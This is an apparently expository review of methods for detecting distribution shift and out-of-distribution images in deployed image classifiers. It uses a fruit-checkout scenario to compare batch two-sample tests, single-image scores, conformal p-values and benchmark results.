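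The AUROC also doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, which probably isn't the intended 5% with ten images. The t-test assumes that V is zero when nothing has changed, but the bounds apply to the whole distribution, and a small normal batch often falls below them by chance. If half of all normal images pass a threshold, fewer than five pass in 38% of normal batches of ten. The t-test also treats ten images at ten thresholds as 100 independent observations, although an image that passes a high threshold also passes all the lower ones. A rough calculation, assuming a very large reference set, puts the false-alarm rate for batches of ten above 20%. The experiments included unchanged batches, but the published measures don't show how often these set off the alarm at the 5% level.

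The comparison did not include KS(conf), a natural candidate because it also tests only the confidence. Unlike coverage-based detection, KS(conf) reacts to both rising and falling confidence, and it kept its intended false-alarm rate in Sun and Lampert's tests.

An operator who prefers coverage-based detection can replace the t-test with a threshold calibrated on normal batches, as in Detectron. Calibrating on 10,000 batches of ten images takes about five seconds, at 0.00047 seconds per batch, plus the time to run the classifier.

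## New classes and harmless changes: what the tests respond to

Even a fast monitor is useful only if its alarms tend to coincide with real problems. One criticism of two-sample tests is that they react to harmless changes in lighting and miss new classes. This is partly right, but some of the apparent evidence for it concerns other issues.

### New lamps and quinces

The null hypothesis, P = Q, excludes every difference between the two distributions, whether or not it causes errors.

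Suppose the shop installs new lamps, which raise the average brightness of every photograph by half a standard deviation, and the classifier still names all the fruit correctly. With 100 images and a very large reference set, a KS test on brightness at the 5% level raises the alarm when the gap exceeds 0.14. The true gap is 0.20, so the test raises the alarm about nine times in ten. A promotion that raises bananas from 5% to 15% of sales has a similar effect. With 1,000 images, the threshold for KS tests on the twenty softmax outputs is 0.06, and an accurate classifier produces a gap of 0.10. Both alarms are correct because the distribution has changed, but neither change has harmed the classifier.

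Now suppose the shop starts selling quinces, which make up 3% of the fruit, and the network gives them the same features and outputs as lemons. If lemons used to be 5% of sales, the share of lemon-like pictures rises to 7.9%. The tests on the softmax outputs need about 4,100 images for a 50% chance of detecting this change. At 500 pieces of fruit a day, that takes eight days, in which the checkout sells about 120 quinces as lemons. When the alarm comes, it looks like a rise in lemon sales. Detection would take longer if the quinces replaced some of the lemons.

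The quinces are harder to detect partly because they affect only 3% of the images, while the lamps affect all of them. An experiment can show how much the kind of shift matters only if new classes fill whole batches and everything else stays the same.

### A missing class is not a new class

Rabanser and colleagues simulated a label shift, like a week in which the shop runs out of bananas, by removing images of one class from their batches. KS tests on the softmax outputs detected the removal in 7% of runs with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. These results don't show how well the tests detect a new class, such as quinces, because every remaining image belonged to a class that the network knew.

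The percentages also combine runs in which a tenth, half or all of the class was missing. For ten equally common classes, an accurate classifier and a very large reference set, the KS formula gives the following batch sizes:

| Part of the class removed | Largest gap in a softmax output | Images for an even chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.009 | about 36,000 |
| Half | 0.047 | about 1,300 |
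| All | 0.10 | about 300 |

With 1,000 images, the tests should therefore detect nearly all the complete removals and some of the half removals, or somewhat more than a third of the runs. With 10,000, they should detect about two-thirds. The measured detection rates, 40% and 70%, are close to these estimates, so the rates are low mostly because so little had changed.

The same study better supports the complaint about harmless alarms. The tests flagged the official split of the MNIST digits because of the slightly tilted sixes described earlier, although the tilt did not harm the classifier. They also flagged a split of COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The reference set showed each object from angles between 0 and 175 degrees, and the batch showed it from the other side. The classifier performed well on the unfamiliar views. When Rabanser and colleagues mixed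 the angles at random, the tests raised no alarm.

One way to judge whether a shift is harmful starts with a classifier two-sample test. A person labels the images that the test's classifier most confidently assigns to the batch, and the operator checks the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. One study found that this requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000. Such a small sample can reveal only a large drop in accuracy. With 50 labels and a true accuracy of 90%, the estimate can easily be off by eight percentage points. The selected images are also the least typical, so accuracy on them may be lower than on the whole batch.

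### Tests on held-out classes

Experiments that train a network on some classes of a dataset and test it on the others give direct evidence, since the images share a source and a style. Jayawardana, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) did this with MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Learning for Out of Distribution Detection*, training on five of the ten classes at a time.

They describe each image by a group of related measurements from several layers of the network. One is the average distance to the five most similar training images. Another is the error that an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds the image. A permutation test then compares 100 images of one class with 100 of another, using the statistic

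δ = Σₖ Cₖ · ξₖ

where ξₖ is the average distance between two images in group k, and Cₖ is a weight that balances the groups. A small δ means that the images in each group are alike. In the earlier brightness example, with values 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 5, 6 and 7 in the other, δ is 1.33 if both weights are ½. The average over all possible regroupings is 2.93. The p-value is the share of regroupings with a δ at least as small as the real one.

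With 3,000 shuffles, most comparisons between different classes gave significant differences, including those between a known and an unknown class. Comparisons within one class generally did not. Jayawardana and colleagues then repeated the experiment with microscope images of 21 bacterial strains from five species. Most pairs of strains differed significantly unless they belonged to the same species. In plots of the bacterial features, most of the unknown cells lay close to known ones, so a detector judging one cell at a time would have had difficulty telling them apart.

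Before calling a group of images a new class, an operator can require that it differ significantly from every known class. This rule needs no Bonferroni correction, even with twenty known classes each tested at the 5% level. If the images are really lemons, one of the known classes, the comparison with lemons will be significant at most 5% of the time, so all twenty comparisons will be significant at most 5% of the time.

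But the procedure needs a group of images that all show the same thing. A laboratory sample may provide this, with hundreds of cells from one strain, but at a checkout, images of quinces are mixed with images of other fruit. The published results also do not show how statistical power changes with fewer than 100 images or with mixed batches.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' comparison also included new classes from ImageNet-O, and MMD on embeddings separated them well from normal images in batches of ten. ImageNet-O comes from the same large collection as the training classes, which limits differences in style. However, Yang and colleagues found some overlap between its classes and the training classes, such as "pastry dough" in ImageNet-O and "dough" in the training set.

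These results show that two-sample tests can detect new classes with 100 images, and sometimes with ten, if the batch contains only new classes and their features differ from those of the known classes. If only some of the images are from new classes, the dilution described earlier weakens the tests, as it would for any other change affecting the same share of images.

### Where single-image studies disagree

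Much of the research on new classes concerns scores for single images. It indicates what a network's outputs and features respond to, but it doesn't measure the power of a batch test, which can add up differences too small to notice in one image.

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same objects in several styles. They tested it on new classes, new styles and combinations of the two. The table gives the AUROC for the highest softmax probability and for their own score, which comes from a modified network.

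| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Score of Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 0.751 | 0.698 |
| Sketches of known classes | 0.755 | 0.845 |
| Sketches of new classes | 0.818 | 0.891 |
| Quick line drawings of known classes | 0.788 | 0.969 |
| Quick line drawings of new classes | 0.805 | 0.974 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that new classes in a familiar style are the hardest to detect. With the softmax score, however, these classes were barely harder to detect than sketches of known classes. The difference was large with the newer score, which improved the detection of unfamiliar styles but not of new classes.

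Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Their ImageNet-OOD dataset contains 31,807 images from 637 classes that are outside the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes but come from the same parent collection. They removed ambiguous cases by hand, such as violas, which look almost identical to violins in photographs. Using the highest softmax probability as the score gave an average AUROC of 0.798 over 13 networks, and none of eight other scores improved on it by even 0.01. On new classes from a different source, the best improvement was 0.055, so some of the apparent progress may have come from detecting the change of source rather than the new classes.

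They also tested whether the scores could separate photographs of new classes from artistic renderings of known ones. All nine scores had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that a rendering of a known class usually received a more suspicious score than a photograph of a new one. Even with untrained networks, which have not learned any classes, the scores tended to flag blurred images, while detection of new classes stayed near chance.

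Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They sorted images from the larger ImageNet collection into eight levels of difference in content and eight in style. For most scores, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest to the highest level of content difference and changed little with style. When the score was the highest softmax probability, each step in content raised the AUROC by 5.6 points on average, and each step in style lowered it by about two.

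The range of styles probably explains much of the disagreement. Long and colleagues point out that their photographs include few drastic changes of style, whereas the other two studies used sketches, line drawings and artistic renderings. When they generated images in more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, many scores rated the images as more suspicious as the style became stranger. A mild change of style therefore seems to make new content slightly harder to recognise, while a drastic one seems to make an image look suspicious by itself. The two kinds of shift also have no common unit, so one step in content may not be comparable with one step in style.

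The studies therefore do not establish that new classes are always harder to detect than new styles. But results on both the graded images and ImageNet-OOD show that detection gets worse as new images come closer to the training data, which suggests that quinces will be hard to tell from lemons.

### Can features for known classes reveal unknown ones?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve this problem, because methods based on a classifier do not measure whether an image came from a different distribution. Low confidence indicates uncertainty about which known class fits the image. An unusual embedding indicates that the image has unusual values of features that the network learned for another purpose.

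To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell known from unknown images using those features. A monitor could not do this in advance because it has no examples of the unknown classes. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might reduce it.

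Detection also depends on which features the detector uses. Keeping only the directions in feature space best suited to a particular set of unknown images raised the AUROC of a distance-based score by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, make the mechanism precise for a linear classifier. If μ₁, …, μₖ are the average inputs of the k known classes, the *semantic difference space* contains every direction that combines the differences between them:

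S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

The theorem assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Under mild conditions on training, the trained classifier ignores every direction at right angles to S. If the averages of two classes differ only in such directions, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both.

Suppose a shop sells bananas, apples and lemons, which differ in shape and colour but all have smooth skin. Suppose also that quinces have the same shape and colour as lemons, but downy skin. Down doesn't help distinguish the three known fruits, so the classifier ignores it and gives quinces the same outputs as lemons. A test on these outputs therefore can't distinguish quinces from lemons. If the shop also sold peaches, down would help identify them, so the classifier might learn to use it, and the quinces could become detectable.

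Long and colleagues found the same effect in ResNet-50, although the theorem does not strictly apply to this nonlinear network. They trained one version on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another with those breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 non-dog classes. They then tested how well each version distinguished 26 unfamiliar breeds from the familiar ones. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 0.74 for the network that had learned the breeds separately and 0.51 for the other. This qualifies the argument of Li and colleagues, because features for known classes can reveal unknown ones if the new classes differ in ways that mattered for predicting the training labels.

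Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem, and Li and colleagues answer the main ones:

- *Train the network to be unsure about sample outliers.* This improved the detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.
- *Add a class for "anything else".* They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
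- *Use an ensemble or another measure of the model's uncertainty.* The uncertainty concerns which known label is right, and it shrinks as training data accumulate. In an experiment with three classes, more training data made detection worse.
- *Model the images themselves instead of their classes.* Suppose known images have values around 0 and unknown ones around 2, with the same spread. A perfect model of the known images finds −2 and 2 equally unlikely, although a value of 2 is much more likely to come from an unknown image.

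The argument is strong against trusting a classifier's confidence on a single image, but weaker against batch tests. A batch test can detect a change even when individual images look normal. If a batch consisted entirely of dogs that the network mistook for cats, the excess of "cat" predictions would trigger the test, although the operator might misread the cause.

A learned test also avoids part of the problem because it trains on the batch, which contains the examples of unknown classes that a detector built beforehand lacks. A test that starts from the pixels could therefore learn that the down on a quince's skin matters. Like the learned tests described earlier, it would probably need many images, and more if only a few of them show quinces.

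### Ignoring changes that should not matter

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) sets a different goal for detectors, which is to flag new classes but accept known classes in an unfamiliar style. In its digit benchmark, a network trained on handwritten digits should accept photographs of house numbers, because these also show the digits 0 to 9, and reject pictures of clothing. A standard score based on the logits failed to separate the two groups.

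Their own score, SEM, tries to cancel out style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here x stands for the features in the last layers, which reflect both content and style. The style features, xₙ, are the average and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer. SEM estimates the probabilities of x and xₙ from the training images, and a low score suggests a new class.

An ordinary picture of a banana might have log p(x) = −10 and log p(xₙ) = −4, for a score of −6. New lamps might lower both values by 6, leaving the score unchanged. A quince under the old lamps might have −16 and −4, for a score of −12. A KS test on these scores would then respond to the quinces but not to the new lamps.

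The cancellation depends on content and style being independent, which is doubtful for fruit. Colour affects the first layer's statistics, but it also helps to distinguish a lemon from a lime. If a new fruit has an unusual colour, SEM may subtract some of the evidence that it is new. In the SEM paper's experiments, the score clearly outperformed earlier ones on digits, everyday objects and chest X-rays, but the experiments tested single images, not batches.

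An operator can also keep an ordinary two-sample test and store a separate reference set for each acceptable condition, such as the old lamps, the new lamps and a sunny morning. The monitor raises the alarm only if the batch differs significantly from every set. As with the comparisons between classes, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% for a batch from any one of these conditions, without a correction for multiple tests. Combining all the images into one reference set would not solve the sunny-morning problem described earlier. Separate sets don't help with unrecorded conditions, and a batch that mixes two conditions can still cause a false alarm.

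### Does a larger shift mean lower accuracy?

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested whether the harmful shifts are the large ones. Their model classifies microscope images of tissue by comparing them with the descriptions "tumor" and "normal". Their reference images came from three hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection that used the same type of scanner. They compared these with images from two other hospitals, each with a different scanner, in 20 batches of 5,000 images per hospital.

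Images from both hospitals were far from the reference set on all four measures of shift. MMD and the Wasserstein distance were about 25 times as large as for normal batches, and a simple classifier easily distinguished the new images from the reference images. But the model's AUROC for recognising tumours fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital and rose slightly at the second. The Mahalanobis distance was about twice as large for the second hospital, where the model did well, as for the first.

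The model's confidence was more informative. Guan and Zhou averaged 2·|p − 0.5| over each batch, where p is the predicted probability of a tumour. This index is 0 if p is 0.5 for every image and 1 if p is either 0 or 1 for every image. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where performance dropped and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. An ordinary two-sample test on the confidence would probably have flagged both hospitals, since it reacts to changes in either direction, so an operator would also have to check whether confidence had gone up or down.

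With only two hospitals, the study can show that a large shift may be harmless, but not how reliably confidence predicts a loss. The twenty batches from each hospital share the same scanner and staining, so they add little independent evidence. The experiments of Long and colleagues with DomainNet suggest that confidence does respond more to harmful changes of style, but can miss moderate ones. In each experiment, they left one style out of training and then tested the network on known objects in that style:

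| New style | Accuracy in familiar styles | Accuracy in the new style | AUROC of the highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick line drawings | 69% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Infographics | 74% | 22% | 0.76 |
| Clip art | 71% | 62% | 0.53 |

The network's accuracy was nine percentage points lower on clip art, yet the shift was barely detectable from its confidence on single images. A score based on distances in the embedding detected clip art better, with an AUROC of 0.74. But an embedding can change without affecting the classifier's output, as Badea and colleagues showed with their chest X-rays. Confidence can also rise on meaningless inputs, as it did on Sun and Lampert's random pixels, so a rise doesn't prove that a shift is harmless. Labelling a few dozen images after an alarm is a more direct check.

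## Judging images one at a time

A checkout has to identify the fruit while it is still on the scale, so it can't wait for 50 photographs before determining whether to rely on its classifier. It can score each photograph as it arrives and handle low-scoring ones differently, for example by asking the customer to pick the fruit from a menu.

Comparing a score with a threshold is a hypothesis test with a sample of one. The share of normal photographs below the threshold is the false-alarm rate, and the share of OOD photographs below it is the power.

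### Scores from the classifier

The simplest score is the highest of the softmax probabilities pₖ:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

It ignores the overall level of the logits. The quince with logits of 5 for lemon, 1 for apple and 0 for banana scores 0.98, and so does a real lemon with logits of 12, 8 and 7. The *energy score* keeps the level:

E(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy score is 5.0 for the quince and 12.0 for the lemon. Many papers reverse the sign, so that a high energy is suspicious. Using the highest logit alone gives similar results, because the two scores never differ by more than the logarithm of the number of classes, or 3.0 for twenty fruits. Both scores help only if unfamiliar images produce lower logits.

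The Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding h instead of the logits:

M(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average embedding of class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around their class averages. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where normal images vary little. For example, two uncorrelated features might have standard deviations of 1 and 3 among lemons. An image 3 units from the lemon average in the first feature then scores 9, while an image 3 units from it in the second scores 1.

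Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, use this distance to judge objects that a detection network has outlined with boxes. Their embedding has 2,048 features, too many to estimate the covariance matrix reliably, so they blend the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. They also take the features from just before the layers built only for the known classes, because those layers may discard information that distinguishes a new class.

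Jaziri and colleagues prove that any compression, including a single score, hides some shifts completely. They also found that different kinds of shift, such as flipped photographs and photographs of butterflies, gave heavily overlapping scores, so you can't tell from a low score whether the camera or the fruit is new.

### Turning a score into a p-value

None of these scores comes with a threshold. A *conformal p-value* supplies one by ranking the new image among n held-out normal images, the calibration set. If low scores are suspicious (for the Mahalanobis distance, this means putting a minus sign in front), the p-value is

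p = (1 + number of calibration images scoring at or below the new one) / (n + 1)

If 11 of 999 calibration photographs score at or below a quince, p is 12/1,000, or 0.012, and the quince triggers an alarm at the 5% level. This is the earlier permutation test with a batch of one. The new image can swap places with any of the n calibration images, which gives n + 1 equally likely arrangements when nothing has changed. As before, if the images are exchangeable, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for any score, even if the classifier is badly calibrated.

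The false-alarm rate is also close to 5% unless the calibration set is tiny. According to *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), a test at level α with n calibration images has a false-alarm rate of at least ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) if no scores are tied. At α = 0.05 with 50 calibration images, this minimum is 2/51, or 3.9%. With fewer than 19 images, p can never be as low as 0.05.

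Lee and colleagues use these ranks to interpret the standard measures. With a large calibration set, the AUROC is one minus the average p-value of OOD images, so an AUROC of 0.77 means an average p-value of 0.23. If the FPR95 threshold lets 95% of normal images pass, FPR95 is one minus the test's power at the 5% level.

### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not satisfy an operator who has only one set. With 99 calibration photographs, the true rate for a particular set usually lies between about 2% and 10%, and a shop with an unlucky set has the same excess of false alarms every day. With 999 photographs, the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues also construct slightly larger p-values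 that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, though these detect somewhat fewer outliers.

Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values of different images dependent. The correlation between any two is only 1/(n + 2), but it adds up when a monitor combines many of them. Fisher's method, for example, raises one alarm for a whole group of m images if −2·Σ log pᵢ is too large. At a nominal 5%, its real false-alarm rate is approximately

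1 − Φ( 1.645 / √(1 + m/n) )

The false-alarm rate is 20.5% when there are three times as many new images as calibration images. It is 5.4% with 50 new images and 1,000 calibration images, so the problem is small for anyone with a large calibration set.

As with batches, false alarms outnumber correct ones when OOD images are rare. At the 5% level, a checkout that weighs 500 pieces of fruit a day flags about 25 normal ones and, if 1% of the fruit is quinces, at most five quinces. That may be acceptable if a flag only opens a menu, but not if it calls a member of staff.

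When staff review the day's photographs in the evening, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can choose which ones to flag. It sorts the day's m conformal p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k images with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share q of the flags are false. With 500 photographs, q = 10% and 999 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags either no photographs or at least five. With a larger calibration set, it could flag just one.

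An average can also hide uneven treatment of different images. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with small and large boxes whose normal scores centre on very different values. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.71 with one threshold for both sizes and 0.92 when each box is ranked only among boxes of its own size. At a checkout, the same may apply to cherries and melons, which fill very different shares of the picture.

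Dividing the calibration images into groups makes the p-values coarser, because each group has fewer images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which ranks images within each class, did well with about 600 calibration images per class. It collapsed on two datasets with fewer than 1,400 training images in all, probably because the p-values became too coarse. An operator who ranked images this way with ten calibration photographs of each fruit could never get a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09.

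### Testing the coordinates of one image

The flow-based models described earlier let us treat the thousands of numbers in one image as a sample. For an in-distribution image, the values the model produces (the latent vector) should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,072 of them. If they really were independent, a KS test on one image could detect a gap as small as 0.025, compared with 0.43 for a test on one score from each of ten images.

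In *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022) tested small groups of images in this latent space. They projected each latent vector onto 50 random directions, ran a KS test on the group's projections in each direction and averaged the statistics. To test a single image, they formed a group from rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of it. The table gives the AUROC for a model trained on CIFAR-10, with training images as the reference.

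| OOD images | 5 real images | 10 real images | 1 image, 10 versions | 1 image, 40 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Going from five real images to ten helped every time. Quadrupling the number of versions made little difference, because copies of one photograph add little new information, though it did help on two sets of grey handwritten characters. Jiang and colleagues also chose how long to train each model by its detection performance on validation data, which seems to require examples of OOD images.

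Their results also show that it is risky to assume the latent vectors of in-distribution images follow a standard normal distribution. With one flow model trained on pictures of clothing, comparing groups of five images with that distribution gave an AUROC of only 0.19 for detecting digits, because the digits fitted the distribution better than the clothing did. Comparing the groups with the latent vectors of real clothing images instead raised the AUROC to 0.98.

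Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test the coordinates of a single latent vector directly. Their first statistic, Anderson–Darling, checks whether the D coordinates follow a standard normal distribution. With the coordinates sorted from smallest to largest, it is

A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ log Φ(zᵢ) + log(1 − Φ(z_{D+1−i})) ]

The first statistic gives more weight to the ends of the distribution than the KS statistic does. The second checks independence by splitting the vector into frequencies, as one would a sound recording, and dividing the standard deviation of their strengths by the average strength. Pure noise gives a value of about 1, and a repeating pattern gives a higher value. The method ranks each statistic against its values for normal images and uses the higher of the two ranks as the image's score.

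| Trained on | OOD images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, coordinate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| House numbers | Faces | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.18 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, the average AUROC was 0.85, against 0.78 for the best of three likelihood-based methods. Reduced contrast was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.60.

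The 0.67 for faces is modest but probably more reliable than some higher figures, because Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's size. They cite an earlier detector that had apparently been detecting the blur in enlarged images. Its AUROC on this pair was 0.999 when its evaluators enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead.

The independence assumption fails here too. Even for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, large patches of plain background showed up as patches in the latent vector, so neighbouring coordinates were far from independent. Fruit on a bare metal scale might well cause the same problem, and a p-value from the textbook distribution of A would then produce too many false alarms.

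Bomatter and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on real images. They use half of the calibration set to rank the two statistics and the other half to set the threshold for the combined score. With 5,000 images, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that a nominal 5% false-alarm rate is below about 20%, but measured rates were close to the intended ones. Applying the conformal formula to the second half would keep the average rate at or below 5% without any assumption about the coordinates. But calibration can't restore the power lost to dependence. The flow also takes time to run. Computing likelihoods took about 0.36 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card. The new test skips the likelihood but still has to convert the image.

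### Treating patches as a batch

*DisCoPatch*, by Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, cuts each image into patches and judges them together. It trains two networks against each other on patches of ImageNet photographs. An autoencoder rebuilds real patches and generates new ones from random numbers, while a discriminator learns to tell the real patches from the other two kinds. Rebuilt patches tend to lack fine detail and generated ones often have the wrong amount of it, so the discriminator learns how much detail a normal photograph has. Only the discriminator runs after deployment.

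Like many networks, the discriminator rescales its responses in batch-normalisation layers. These layers use the averages of the current group of patches instead of those stored during training, so each patch's score depends on the other patches in the group.

The supplement to *DisCoPatch* (2025) compares stored averages with the current batch's averages on whole images. On new classes similar to ImageNet's, stored averages gave an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The current batch's averages gave 0.65 for a batch of one, 0.90 for 16 images and 0.99 for 64. But every batch was either entirely normal or entirely OOD, which no one can guarantee at a checkout. Making each batch from patches of one photograph solves this problem, because the patches are then all normal or all OOD.

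The standard version takes 64 random patches of 64 by 64 pixels from an image of 256 by 256 and averages their scores. These patches are far from independent. Together they have four times the area of the image, so they overlap heavily. Using more of them therefore soon stops helping:

| Patches per image | AUROC, similar new classes | AUROC, blur, noise and other damage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
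| 16 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 512 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Because the patches overlap, a test that treated 64 patches as 64 independent observations would be invalid. The overlap is not a problem if the operator averages the patch scores and ranks that average among the averages of normal photographs, since each photograph then counts once. DisCoPatch also takes only 1.6 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the other detectors in the comparison take 9 to 31.

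The results on damaged images make sense, given what the discriminator learns. The results on new classes are harder to explain, because the training uses no class labels and a small patch often shows only part of an object. The discriminator may partly detect differences in how the datasets' photographs were collected, resized or compressed. Lee and colleagues propose checking for this in object detection by scoring boxes that contain only background. If the detector responds only to objects, its AUROC on these boxes should be 0.5. A shop could run the same check with photographs of the empty scale.

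### Single images and batches on aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz compared single-image scores with batch tests on aerial photographs, with drones in mind. They trained three networks (ResNet18, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) to recognise types of landscape in one collection, RESISC45, then tested them on two others, AID and UCMerced. They kept only the classes that each pair of collections shared, so the experiment covers covariate shift but not new classes. ResNet18's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on UCMerced and from 97% to 88% on AID. ViT-B/16 lost the least accuracy, falling from 99% to 91% on UCMerced and from 98% to 93% on AID.

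The table shows the single-image results for ResNet18 on UCMerced. NCI is another score based on the embedding, and ReAct and ASH alter the network's internal activations before computing a score.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Highest logit | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.77 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
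| NCI | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| ReAct | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| ASH | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The batch tests compared the networks' embeddings in groups of 16, 32 and 64 images. Four came from Seldon's Alibi Detect package: KS, MMD, the Cramér–von Mises test (which averages the squared gap between two cumulative distributions, whereas KS uses the largest gap) and a test based on differences in density. Four came from another package, NannyML: KS again and the Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances between distributions.

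Detection generally improved with batch size. The Cramér–von Mises test already had a high detection rate with 16 images, while the Hellinger distance had a low one in small batches. The ranking changed with the network and the dataset, so an operator can't simply adopt the top-ranked test. Speed also depended on the software. Alibi Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's, and Alibi Detect's MMD test was quick because it used the graphics card.

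Almansour and Tonguz correctly conclude that batch tests detect more but respond later. Single-image scores can still contain enough information to detect a shift, because averaging them over a batch makes the shift easier to detect when every image has shifted. If the Mahalanobis scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a shift of about one standard deviation. At the 5% level, a test on one image then detects the shift about 28% of the time, and a test on the average score of 16 images detects it more than 99% of the time.

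A drone that takes one picture a second would need 16 seconds to fill that batch, and longer to collect independent pictures, because successive ones overlap. But flagging every shifted picture would be excessive. ResNet18 still labelled 84% of the UCMerced photographs correctly, so a perfect single-image detector would mostly have rejected correct labels.

### Current benchmark results

Most papers on new detectors report results on OpenOOD, a benchmark that uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as normal. Its "near" OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain new classes similar to the known ones. Its "far" sets include close-ups of textures. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) gives results for ResNet50, with and without an added signal from the network's feature space. The table shows the AUROC of some of the paper's scores and of DisCoPatch.

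| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Energy with the added signal | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| DisCoPatch, 64 patches | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The energy score improves on softmax for textures but not for new classes that resemble the training classes. Changing the network can matter as much as changing the score. With one network in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the highest softmax probability alone reached 0.84 on NINCO, slightly more than ResNet50's energy score reached with the added signal.

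Another kind of score comes from vision-language models, which are trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its description similar embeddings. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) describes three detectors built on them. MCM compares the image with the names of the known classes, NegLabel adds names of other things, and InterNeg improves the choice of those added names. If "lemon" is a known class and "quince" is an added name, a picture of a quince is suspicious when it matches "quince" better than "lemon". The added names give the detector information about possible unknown classes that an ordinary classifier lacks, but the operator has to choose them well.

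*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 on textures and 0.84 on NINCO for a detector of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the detector reached 0.92 from single images, while the flow-based test by Zhang and colleagues reached only 0.70 with batches of 200. The newer method has an advantage in this comparison because its model was trained on captioned pictures from the internet, which probably included most of the CIFAR-100 classes.

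Even these detectors are hard to use when new classes resemble the training classes. The one that scored 0.84 on NINCO had an FPR95 of 0.61. Depending on which images count as positive, it either misses 61% of images from new classes at a 5% false-alarm rate or flags 61% of normal images to catch 95% of the new ones.

The benchmarks are also flawed, because some of their OOD images contain ImageNet objects. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) cites a manual check of 400 images from each of several OOD datasets, which removed every such image and left only 208 from SSB-hard. A detector that correctly accepts an image containing an ImageNet object is scored as wrong, so SSB-hard can make detectors look worse than they are.

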